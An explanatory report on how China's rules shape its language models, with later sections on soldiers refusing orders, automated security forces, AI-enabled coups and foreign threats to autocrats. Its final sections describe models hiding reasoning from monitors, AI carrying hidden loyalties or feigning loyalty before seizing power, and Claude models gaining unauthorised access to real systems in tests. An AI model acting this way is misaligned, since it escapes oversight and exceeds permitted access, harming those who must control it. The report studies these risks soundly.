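China's main rules for language models, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve ideals that includes patriotism, harmony and, as the Party defines them, democracy and freedom. It also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before launch, a company whose service could sway public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

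The Measures do not define an acceptable answer. In February 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document that translated their requirements into numerical tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

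The limit on refusals covers some questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't satisfy the regulator with a model that refuses every political question. This gives the company a reason to teach the model the official account.

The government has kept adding to these rules. From April to July 2025 the regulator ran a campaign against the "abuse" of AI, which included stricter filtering of political content. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated material and embed a hidden label that identifies the provider. An amended Cybersecurity Law that mentions AI for the first time took effect in January 2026, and a law on ethnic unity followed in July.

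### Where the line enters a model

The first opportunity is the training data. The 2024 document tells companies to sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, which includes political content that the Measures ban. The regulator reported that one developer, BaiChuan, had stopped using questionable sources and tightened its rules for collecting web pages. But censors had deleted a great deal from the Chinese internet long before any AI company arrived, and state media had filled much of the space, so even a developer with no political instructions would train its model on text shaped by the Party.

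Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the answers they want. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that later training suppresses facts the model has already learned. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often made false statements about the Tiananmen protests or the banned religious movement Falun Gong, but occasionally answered the same questions correctly. They could hardly have done so if the facts had been missing from their training data. The researchers selected 90 questions that Qwen3 tended to get wrong, so their results do not measure how often it misleads ordinary users.

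A developer that runs its model as an online service can also filter its inputs and outputs. Companies must keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, and some use a second AI model to recognise sensitive content that contains none of them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 on 646 sensitive topics in Chinese through the company's interface for programmers. Some requests produced only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". Early users of DeepSeek's app also saw answers appear and then vanish, which is consistent with a filter checking the output while the model was still writing. Downloading the model and running it privately removes these filters but not the effects of its training, and *R1dacted* (2025) describes censorship within R1 itself.

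People still check the models and their training data. The 2024 document requires companies to inspect at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and to employ enough monitoring staff for the size of their service. The regulator's teams also test models with political questions. But this takes far less labour than censoring social media, where somebody or something has to judge every post. Once a company corrects its model, the correction applies to every later conversation. Of the Chinese systems described so far, this one probably comes closest to replacing human officials.

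### Refusals, omissions and false statements

Pan and Xu found examples of models keeping to the official line by refusing to answer, by leaving things out and by stating something false.

| Type of answer | Example | What the user can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model apologises and says it can only provide objective information. | The subject is off limits. |
| Omission | An answer about internet censorship describes lawful management of the internet and leaves out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites. | Very little, without prior knowledge. |
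| False statement | An answer describes Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese weapons scientist. | Nothing, without checking elsewhere. |

They asked four Chinese and five foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations with each model. The questions covered events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 3%.

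Pan and Xu also counted answers that omitted or misstated the key facts. These made up about 22% of DeepSeek's answers, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. BaiChuan's figure was only 8%, even though it refused more often than any other model. A company can evidently comply through refusals or through incomplete and false answers, and a single censorship score would not distinguish between them.

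Regulation is the most likely explanation for the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one based on a version released before the Measures took effect. But the sample included only four Chinese models, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

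Refusals have since become a poorer guide to censorship. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, compared more than 20 recent models from several countries, using hundreds of political questions in five languages. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed Beijing's position instead. In one exception, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the groups that had documented the abuses.

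*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) traces this change across four generations of Qwen models that can interpret images. The researchers tested nine models, seven of them Chinese, mainly with photographs on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the Hong Kong protests. Two AI judges assessed 21,708 responses, and in a sample of 200 their labels matched the majority view of human experts about 89% of the time. From one Qwen generation to the next, refusals fell while answers that advanced the government's account became more common. Such an answer might describe the man who stood in front of tanks in 1989 as part of a military parade. The newer models also differed in size and design, so politics may not explain the whole trend. Commercial pressure could also have contributed, since customers dislike a chatbot that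 refuses to answer.

The shift from refusing questions to leaving things out of answers makes censorship harder to detect, because a refusal shows users that something is missing. It also makes older research look more reassuring than it should. *R1dacted* reports that QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba model, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts, but readers can infer little from that count about how many of the other answers left something out.

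Later measurements that count distortion as well as refusal give much higher figures. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes tests by two companies that sell or publish modified versions of these models. According to the Chinese version, *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), one of them, Interpretic AI, put 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's list to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, and another AI model judged 98 of the answers to be censored. Interpretic has an interest in a high number, and nobody had replicated the test by November. But the German AI company Aleph Alpha found a similar pattern with 967 topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

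Studies disagree about how much the language of a question affects the answer. Yang and colleagues found that asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an answer that followed the official account. Ozerov also found that answers supported Beijing more in Chinese than in English, and generally less when the model was told it was working for an American company. But *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. One possible reason for the disagreement is that finished chatbots may have filters that the bare models lack. Censorship may also be weaker in less common languages. In May 2025 the research project SpeechMap found that Qwen3 censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less thoroughly in English, and only patchily in Finnish.

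### Bias in Western models

Models from democracies also have political leanings, and researchers have repeatedly found that American ones lean left on domestic issues. Some also favour Beijing when the conversation is in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026) reports this for GPT-4o and Claude Opus in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Ko (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* and found that their positions could change with the language. Ko is a Taiwanese legislator and not a neutral source, but Ozerov also found official Chinese terms for Taiwan in the output of OpenAI's latest image model. Chinese censorship may be reaching these models through their training data, even though no censorship law applies to their developers.

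*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Western models Claude and GPT also refused questions about political figures, and did so more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person. The Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused a very high share of questions in Russian.

American and Chinese chatbots differ in who decides their political limits and what alternatives users have. An American company can choose a cautious or biased policy, but a competitor can choose another, and both can publish criticism of the government. Washington does apply some pressure through an executive order of July 2025, which told federal agencies to buy only models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. Officials could abuse that standard, but the order concerns what the government buys,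 and a company can still offer the public a model that ridicules the president. In China, every public chatbot has to pass the same political test, which the ruling party controls. Chinese models may differ in style and strictness, but no company can lawfully offer users a case for ending one-party rule.

### The Ethnic Unity Law

China's new Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress applies these controls in languages where they are still weak. The law, in force since 1 July 2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and requires parents to bring up their children to love the Communist Party. Wei (2026), in *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, compares the final text with two drafts. The first draft required online platforms to take prompt action against content that undermines ethnic unity, while the final version requires them to stop transmitting it immediately, remove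 it, keep records and report it to the authorities. The same article encourages the use of AI for exchanges between ethnic groups.

*AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) divides AI's role in enforcing the law into policing, learning and producing. Policing means finding, deleting and reporting forbidden content, and warning officials of trouble before it surfaces. Chinese platforms already do some of this for posts in Chinese, which AI can scan and delete within seconds, according to StratNews Global's *China Turns AI Into Global Control Machinery*. The technology is less capable in minority languages than the law assumes. Commercial models that Lopez and Ottinger tested wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked.

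Any developer would want to stop its model from writing hate speech in Kazakh, so the failure is not specific to political censorship. Like the patchy censorship in Finnish, it suggests that companies train their models to behave mainly in widely used languages, and that the training carries over poorly to others. However, a model that writes hate speech in Kazakh may still recognise it in somebody else's post, so the test does not show that automated policing would fail.

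To learn a minority language, AI needs enough text and speech in it. The law promotes digitising these languages even as it moves children into Mandarin classrooms. According to Korea JoongAng Daily (2025), Ryan and colleagues found that the government was developing language models to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean across text, video and audio. Lopez and Ottinger think the state has made progress with this data, but that the benefits have not reached commercial models.

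The state can use language models to produce both material it wants minorities to see and intelligence about the people it wants to watch. For example, a single official could ask a model for a hundred patriotic stories in Tibetan, a job that once required writers who knew the language and were willing to do it. Lopez and Ottinger say that AI was already being used for some of this work before the law took effect. Eight UN human rights experts wrote to Beijing about the law in April 2026 but did not mention AI in their concerns.

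The gaps in the political controls in Kazakh and Mongolian may not protect speakers of those languages for long. Better data will narrow the gaps, and schooling in Chinese will make them matter less. A child who learns to read and write mainly in Chinese will probably also use AI in Chinese, where the controls work best.

### What users come to believe

Researchers have studied the output of Chinese models much more thoroughly than its effect on users' beliefs. Some of the best evidence on censorship in general comes from an experiment that the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang published in 2019. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone had little effect, because the students rarely looked for political news. When the researchers temporarily rewarded some of them for reading foreign news, many kept reading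 it afterwards, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially.

An unconstrained chatbot might have a similar effect without the rewards. Someone who asks why a website will not load, or what happened in their home town in 1967, could get a political answer without looking for one. The constraints prevent this accidental exposure, and most users will never notice them because they mainly want help with work or homework. A smooth official answer probably protects the regime better than a refusal, which might lead a curious student to look elsewhere. The leadership evidently takes the danger seriously, as China's security minister has warned that AI threatens ideological security.

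Answers that follow the party line can't hide a lockdown or unpaid wages from the people affected, although a chatbot may persuade workers to blame a local boss instead of the Party. Heavy-handed answers can remind users that they are reading propaganda. The answers probably influence users most on distant history, foreign countries and political ideas, where people have little experience of their own to check them against. A future reformer would need to think differently from the Party on these same subjects.

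### What the leaders themselves learn

The constraints could mislead officials as well as the public. A model that a government office installs on its own network still carries its developer's political training. Suppose a provincial office asks one to summarise a thousand complaints about land seizures. If the model has learned to avoid criticism of the Party, the summary may blame a few bad village heads and omit complaints about more senior officials. Beijing could then get a rosier picture even if nobody lied. This danger is plausible but undocumented, and it would add to the distortions that officials already introduce.

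Censoring public models need not deprive the Chinese government of accurate information. The 2023 Measures apply to services for the public in China, so an agency could use an unconstrained model internally. The Party has long made a similar exception for news, circulating confidential bulletins to officials about events that newspapers could not cover. The security services also need models with information about forbidden subjects, because software can't catch a coded reference to Tiananmen without some information about what happened there. Even a constrained model may retain enough of this information to be useful. Casademunt and colleagues found that censored Qwen models were good at identifying which of their own answers were false.

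However, giving officials better information than the public would revive Caplan's dilemma. The people closest to power would know the most about the system's failures, like the Soviet officials who were allowed to travel. The Party could limit the models that provide this information to a small group of analysts, but those analysts would then control what the leader learns.

### What the constraints cost in capability

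Political controls have not kept Chinese models from becoming useful. Mathematics and programming, where AI has made much of its recent progress, have little to do with politics. Compliance takes time and money, but writing a few thousand test questions costs far less than training a leading model. China's shortage of computing power is probably a much greater handicap.

Distrust abroad may be a larger drawback. *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026) calls this a "stability tax" and reports that DeepSeek's downloads fell from 171 million to 35 million, while several governments banned it. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues the opposite. Qwen's success supports this view. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, Qwen has more than three billion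 downloads, and its users include Airbnb and Uber. Both accounts may be right, because a member of the public choosing a chatbot may care about censorship, while a company that wants to sort customers' messages has little reason to ask its model about Tiananmen.

These models could also cause harm outside politics. Hirundo, the other company covered in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, asked a small Qwen coding model to write the same web service for different clients. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs when the client was an American defence contractor and 59% when it was a Chinese one. Hirundo could not tell whether the gap was intentional, and it had picked this task from 11 because the gap was clearest there. If larger tests confirm the result, foreign companies will have a much stronger reason to avoid these models than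 the way they answer questions about history.

### Removing the constraints

The political constraints in open-weight models seem fairly easy to weaken by retraining. Interpretic's modified version of Qwen3.8-27B censored four of 113 questions, down from 98. Hirundo reports a drop from 46.6% to 4.0% on its own set of 500 questions. Both companies were testing their own products, and Interpretic notes that fuller answers are not necessarily correct. Independent researchers had more limited success. Casademunt and colleagues got more truthful answers from Qwen by training it for honesty on unrelated subjects, but none of their methods removed every falsehood. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards Beijing, though the original lean could still reappear.

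This weakens China's influence abroad more than its control at home. A European company can use a Chinese model and remove most of its politics. A student in Chengdu would have to get a modified version past the Great Firewall, which has blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, since 2023. Unofficial mirrors exist, but the student would also need a powerful computer. Few people will go to this trouble unless they already doubt the official account, just as few of the students in Beijing used their free access to read political news. For those who do, a model on their own computer has an advantage over a website, because it can answer questions without sending them to a company that might report them.

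A dictatorship with no AI industry can also download an open-weight model, American or Chinese, and retrain it to follow its own party line. This is much cheaper than building a model, and the original developer cannot prevent it.

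## Soldiers who refused orders, and what automated forces would change

Once a crowd has filled a city's streets, a government's control over news and chatbots matters less than whether its soldiers will use force. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing, but the army went in without him and killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. In Leipzig that October, and in Moscow in August 1991, forces held back, which helped bring down their regimes. Automated forces might remove soldiers' refusal as a check on rulers, so it matters how strong that check has been.

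### Beijing, Leipzig and Moscow

Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's best-equipped. A six-hour video of his secret court martial appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990.

The trial transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) shows that Xu's refusal was limited. On 18 May 1989 he left hospital to receive orders. His superiors wanted 15,000 of his troops in Beijing within two days, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. Xu asked what the "other weapons" on the list were, and they told him heavy machine guns. He then objected that the protests were a mass political movement and needed a political solution. If force was necessary, he said, the police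 should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He told the court that in Beijing, unlike in a war, "good people and bad people are mixed together".

Yet Xu passed the order on to his army's political commissar by secure telephone and did nothing to stop the troops. He thought the unit should carry out the order, but he would not take part himself. He reminded his superiors that they had appointed him and could dismiss him, and they did dismiss him. His army was among those that led the assault on the night of 3 June. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

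Xu's notes from the meeting mention a deployment of 50,000 troops, nearly a third of whom would have come from his army. The leadership had 16 days to replace him and bring in other units, and it sent tens of thousands of soldiers (The New York Times, *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*, 2025). Prosecutors at his trial evidently worried about the example he had set. They complained about foreign news reports of his refusal and leaflets in the square that called him a hero of democracy.

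About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and Party militia members, and many residents expected a massacre like the one in Beijing. Some militia members had failed to report for duty. Three local Party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The acting district Party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin for instructions, but Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership, did not call back in time. Hackenberg pulled the forces back. Berlin never gave an order to shoot that evening, so nobody in Leipzig disobeyed one.

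Moscow had a clearer case of disobedience. On 18 August 1991 a group of hard-liners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, detained Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they sent tanks into Moscow and announced that they had taken power. They wanted Alpha, a KGB special unit, to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin and tens of thousands of supporters had gathered. Alpha's officers refused, and several senior commanders quietly sided with Yeltsin. The officers had reason to distrust their leaders. That January, Alpha had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, where more than a dozen civilians died, and the leadership in Moscow then denied responsibility. On 21 August the defence minister withdrew the troops and the coup collapsed.

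### When a refusal stops repression

A refusal stops repression only if leaders cannot find willing replacements in time. Suppose any one of ten units could clear a square, and each has an even chance of refusing. If the units decide independently, all ten will refuse about once in a thousand times. Refusals are much more likely to succeed when officers know what others are doing and expect them to refuse too.

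In Moscow, officers could see colleagues wavering, and Yeltsin, an elected president, offered them another authority to obey. The plotters also had only hours to replace a specialist unit. In Beijing, the leadership had more than two weeks to find a replacement, and Xu did not try to persuade other commanders to join him.

The leaders' resolve also mattered. In China, Deng Xiaoping was determined to clear the square and had already sidelined the Party's general secretary, who disagreed. Krenz hesitated, and the plotters in Moscow gave up after three deaths in the streets.

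Automated forces would have changed these events less than one might expect. Xu's refusal did not stop the crackdown. In Leipzig, the order to use force never came, so obedient machines would not have used it. In Moscow, machines that obeyed the defence minister could have captured the parliament, while machines that obeyed only the head of state would have protected Gorbachev from the plotters. However, leaders hesitate partly because they doubt their troops, and Krenz might have been bolder if he had been certain that the forces in Leipzig would obey.

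### The cost of loyal guards

Rulers face what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma: an army strong enough to protect them is also strong enough to remove them. A ruler can weaken the army, split it into rival forces or promote loyal officers over able ones, but each of these makes the army worse at fighting invaders or suppressing a revolt. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) describes a similar problem with civilian supporters, in which autocrats need competent people to help them govern but such people make dangerous rivals.

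Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith helped develop, explains how rulers buy loyalty. A ruler needs the support of a winning coalition (of size W) chosen from a larger pool of eligible people, the selectorate (of size S). If W is small, the cheapest way to keep the coalition loyal is to give its members private rewards such as money, jobs and chances to steal. If W is large, there are too many people to pay individually, and the ruler does better to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and schools.

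Members of the coalition also stay loyal because a rival who promises them great rewards might replace them after taking power. In a simple version of the theory, their chance of a place in the next coalition is W/S, so rulers prefer a small coalition and a large pool of possible replacements.

The theory predicts that rulers will purge their coalition when they fear a coup and widen it when they fear a revolt. Supporters also become less loyal when they think the ruler is dying, because their rewards may soon stop. To test these predictions, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used the leader's health and experience, the economy and existing institutions to estimate the risk of a coup and of a revolt. These estimates predicted changes in institutions at least as well as actual coups and revolts did. That makes sense if rulers act early, since a successful purge prevents the coup they feared.

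Suppose a ruler replaces a million security staff with machines run by 20,000 engineers and operators. The figures for pay and the pool of recruits are invented.

| | Human force | Automated force |
|---|---|---|
| People on the payroll | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Annual pay per person | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Annual wage bill | $15 billion | $3 billion |
| People who must refuse to disable a tenth of the force | 100,000 | 2,000 |
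| Trusted, qualified people to choose from | 50 million | 100,000 |
| Chance of a job under the next ruler | 2% | 20% |

With one-fiftieth as many people, each paid ten times as much, the wage bill falls by 80%. But each person runs fifty times as large a share of the force, and a few dozen who control software updates might be able to stop all of it. The staff also have less to fear from a change of ruler, because the next one will need their skills and will have few other people to hire.

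The ruler could divide the entire old wage bill among the 20,000, paying each of them $750,000 a year. That might buy a lot of loyalty. But a foreign government or a domestic rival would have far fewer people to bribe than before.

However, a ruler's winning coalition, the group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power, is much smaller than the payroll. Few of the million guards could have threatened the ruler on their own, but a few hundred senior officers could. Automation might therefore leave the coalition about the same size, with engineers replacing some of the generals.

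### How AI could free a ruler from supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a state. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Its proposed safeguards are for democracies, but it says the danger exists under any political system. A sitting dictator would have a head start because he already has the authority to procure the weapons and decide who commands them.

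The most direct route is to make AI workers and weapons loyal to a single person. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to deploy robots because of tension with a rival power. The robots' developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. In a dictatorship, the law would be an even weaker obstacle because the ruler controls the courts. If AI also did most civilian work, strikes would lose much of their power, and the ruler could even discard the allies who helped install the system.

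An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while furthering somebody else's interests. A ruler might use this to keep secret control of weapons that a general nominally controls. But Forethought thinks the heads of AI projects are best placed to create hidden loyalties, and they could use one against the ruler. Once a company's internal AI has a hidden loyalty, the person it secretly serves can have it build the same loyalty into later systems, including military ones. A ruler with little technical knowledge would have to trust auditors, who would probably depend on AI themselves.

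The other danger is exclusive access to the most capable AI. A ruler with such access could use it to plan, break into opponents' computers and look for plots, but a security chief who had it instead could use it against the ruler. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a plotter might need to control only part of an automated army.

AI could make a ruler much more secure or much less so, depending on who controls it. The guardianship dilemma would disappear only if the ruler could verify that the machines would obey him without relying on anyone who might betray him. Otherwise, the dilemma would apply to engineers instead of soldiers.

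Replacing soldiers with robots would also be expensive for some time. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. A million guards each working 2,000 hours a year work two billion hours in total. Robots would cost $36 billion for the same hours at $18 an hour, more than double the guards' wages in the example above, and $2 billion at $1 an hour. But they would first have to be able to do the job, and nobody yet sells a robot that can search a flat, question the people in it and take one of them away.

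### Automation and purges in China

China's leaders still depend on large numbers of armed people. The People's Liberation Army has about two million active members, and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals with unrest, has several hundred thousand more. Since 2018 the armed police have answered only to the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. At a parade in September 2025 the army displayed drone aircraft, unmanned submarines and four-legged robots. These machines could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan, but they could not occupy a hostile city for a month. The police robots now patrolling some Chinese streets leave any confrontation to officers.

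Xi has controlled the army mainly by replacing its commanders. In January 2026, China announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission and supposedly Xi's closest military ally, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the commission's Joint Staff Department. The Party expelled both men in September. Xinhua, the official news agency, said they had been disloyal, "formed cliques and factions" and engaged in corruption involving exceptionally large sums, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). The army's newspaper said their expulsion had eliminated a political danger, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026).

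The purge goes far beyond these two. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that China had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022 (Li 2026, *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*). On 29 October the Party expelled another 33 people. Only two of the commission's seven seats were then filled, one of them by Xi (Mann 2026, *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*).

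Selectorate theory would predict purges like these from a leader who feared a coup. But nobody has published evidence of a plot, the corruption may be real, and factional rivalry could also explain much of what happened. The purge does suggest that Xi still considers disloyal generals dangerous and has no machines that would let him ignore them. But he removed the country's most senior general without any visible resistance, which is evidence that he may not need such machines to deal with them.

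The purge has drawbacks for Xi as well. It may have made the army less capable, because Zhang Youxia and Liu were among the few senior officers with combat experience. Xi has also had to rely on other people to carry it out. General Zhang Shengmin, who led the purge, is now the commission's only member besides Xi and has joined the Politburo, according to *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026). Software that monitors officials might let Xi depend less on such investigators, but he would still need people to run it.

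Corruption would make automation riskier. The military would buy robots through the same procurement system that the authorities have been investigating. An official who takes bribes to approve faulty missiles might also approve a drone control system without checking whose orders it will follow.

### Whether the machines would stay loyal

Some people think AI will make authoritarian states less secure because nobody can guarantee that it will stay loyal. There is good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably shape a model's character. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of AI models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

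An army can test a drone's obedience thousands of times in exercises, but it cannot fully rehearse an uprising or a struggle between two people who both claim to be head of state. A ruler therefore has reason to worry that a model trained to obey in routine situations might behave differently in the kind of crisis he bought it for.

Models are also getting harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A security service that checks a model's written reasoning for disloyalty could therefore miss it. Researchers are developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity, and a dictatorship could use these too.

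Models have already done things that their developers did not authorise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests. The company had removed the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and an outside evaluator's error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A ruler would be unlikely to want an army that pursued its orders in this way, even though the models were not plotting against anyone.

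Other evidence is more encouraging for anyone who wants obedient machines. OpenAI found that training a model on realistic scenarios to show good traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, improved its behaviour broadly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one small open model. The training also made that model harder to corrupt by asking it to play a harmful character. Results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. Neither study trained a model to be loyal to a ruler. But willingness to accept correction is one of the traits a dictator would want most, so research that makes AI safer could also make it more useful for repression.

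In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. That combination could be dangerous for a ruler, because years of good behaviour from weaker systems might persuade a government to dismiss its human guards just before it installed systems whose loyalty was much harder to check. Forethought raises the possibility that a coup could succeed with AI that only pretended to be loyal and later took power for itself.

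In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues more broadly that even the strictest authoritarian governments cannot hold autonomous AI to account, partly because the law cannot assign blame to a system that is not a legal person and does not respond to punishment. This is a serious problem for courts, but a dictator needs obedience rather than someone to blame, and can switch off or retrain a system without winning a lawsuit. Veitch also compares AI to pollution that blows across a border whatever the government there decides, but the comparison would fit better if the AI could resist being switched off.

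Automated forces would only need to be more dependable than soldiers, who also desert, take bribes and change sides. But copies of the same model would tend to fail together. If ten human units each had an independent 5% chance of refusing an order, the chance that all ten would refuse would be about one in ten trillion. If a single model ran all ten units and every copy responded the same way, the chance would be one in 20. With two models from separate developers, each running half the force, it would be one in 400, provided their failures were unrelated.

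Unreliable machines would not necessarily protect the public. Xu objected because he could see that civilians would die. A faulty model might refuse to fire for no good reason, but it might also fire without an order or obey a forged one. Forethought notes that AI systems usually have less context than people and are easier to fool. A model might also refuse because its original developer trained it to avoid harming people, but a government with access to the model's parameters could try to remove that training.

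To guard against coups, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, divide command of autonomous weapons among officers or require several people to approve their orders, and fit an off-switch that does not depend on the AI. A dictator who doubted the machines, or the engineers who built them, would have good reason to do the same. But each officer whose approval was needed, and each technician who could reach the switch, could then refuse, and the ruler would have far fewer people to replace them with than Beijing had in 1989.

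## How foreign threats affect the survival of autocrats

A foreign enemy can give officers a reason to stay loyal to a ruler they might otherwise desert. It can also beat the ruler's army, drain the budget or help the opposition. Comparisons of many autocracies suggest that when a country faces a lasting foreign threat, coups become rarer but popular unrest becomes more common.

### The rally effect

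People often support their leaders more during an international crisis, which political scientists call the rally effect. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, recorded approval of Vladimir Putin at 71% in February 2022 and 83% in March, after he ordered the invasion of Ukraine. Some Russians were probably afraid to tell a pollster what they thought. But Putin's approval had also jumped in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and criticism was much less dangerous.

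The public support a government gains from a foreign conflict can be brief. On 30 March 1982, police in Buenos Aires broke up a large union protest against Argentina's military government. Three days later the government seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, and crowds filled the city's main square to cheer. British forces retook the islands in June. The president, General Galtieri, lost office within days, and the military gave up power the following year.

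Rallies also put crowds on the streets, which makes autocrats nervous. In May 1999, a month before the tenth anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Students protested at the American embassy in Beijing, and some arrived in buses that the authorities had helped to provide. The government ended the protests after a few days, probably because it feared the crowds might start complaining about the Party.

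### A ruler, an opposition and a foreign power

A foreign threat could help an autocrat even if citizens did not rally behind the regime. *Autocratic Stability in the Shadow of Foreign Threats* (Di Lonardo, Sun and Tyson, 2020) shows this with a mathematical model of a ruler, a domestic opposition and a foreign power that the ruler's policies harm.

The ruler first chooses a level of domestic security. More security makes a challenge less likely to succeed but reduces the ruler's benefit from holding office. The opposition, which knows its own strength, then decides whether to try to seize power, at some loss to itself. Finally, the foreign power sees who is in charge and decides whether to remove them, also at some loss to itself. In the basic model an intervention always succeeds. The opposition may then take over, or somebody else may, and the foreign power cannot be sure whether that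 person will be friendly.

In the model, a hostile ruler with more domestic security does less harm to the foreign power, presumably because money spent on police can't be spent on action abroad. Bocconi University's *When Superpower Barks Dictators Bite*, a plain-language account of the research, instead says that security makes intervention more expensive. Under either explanation, removing a ruler with enough security is not worth it to the foreign power.

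The foreign power intervenes if

(chance that the next ruler is friendly) × (harm from the present ruler) > cost of intervening.

Let *q* be the chance that the opposition takes over after an intervention against the ruler, and *p* the chance that anyone else who took over would be friendly to the foreign power. The chance of a friendly successor is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p* if the opposition is friendly, but only (1 − *q*)*p* if it is hostile. A ruler whose opponents share the foreign power's aims is therefore in more danger of intervention and needs more security to prevent it.

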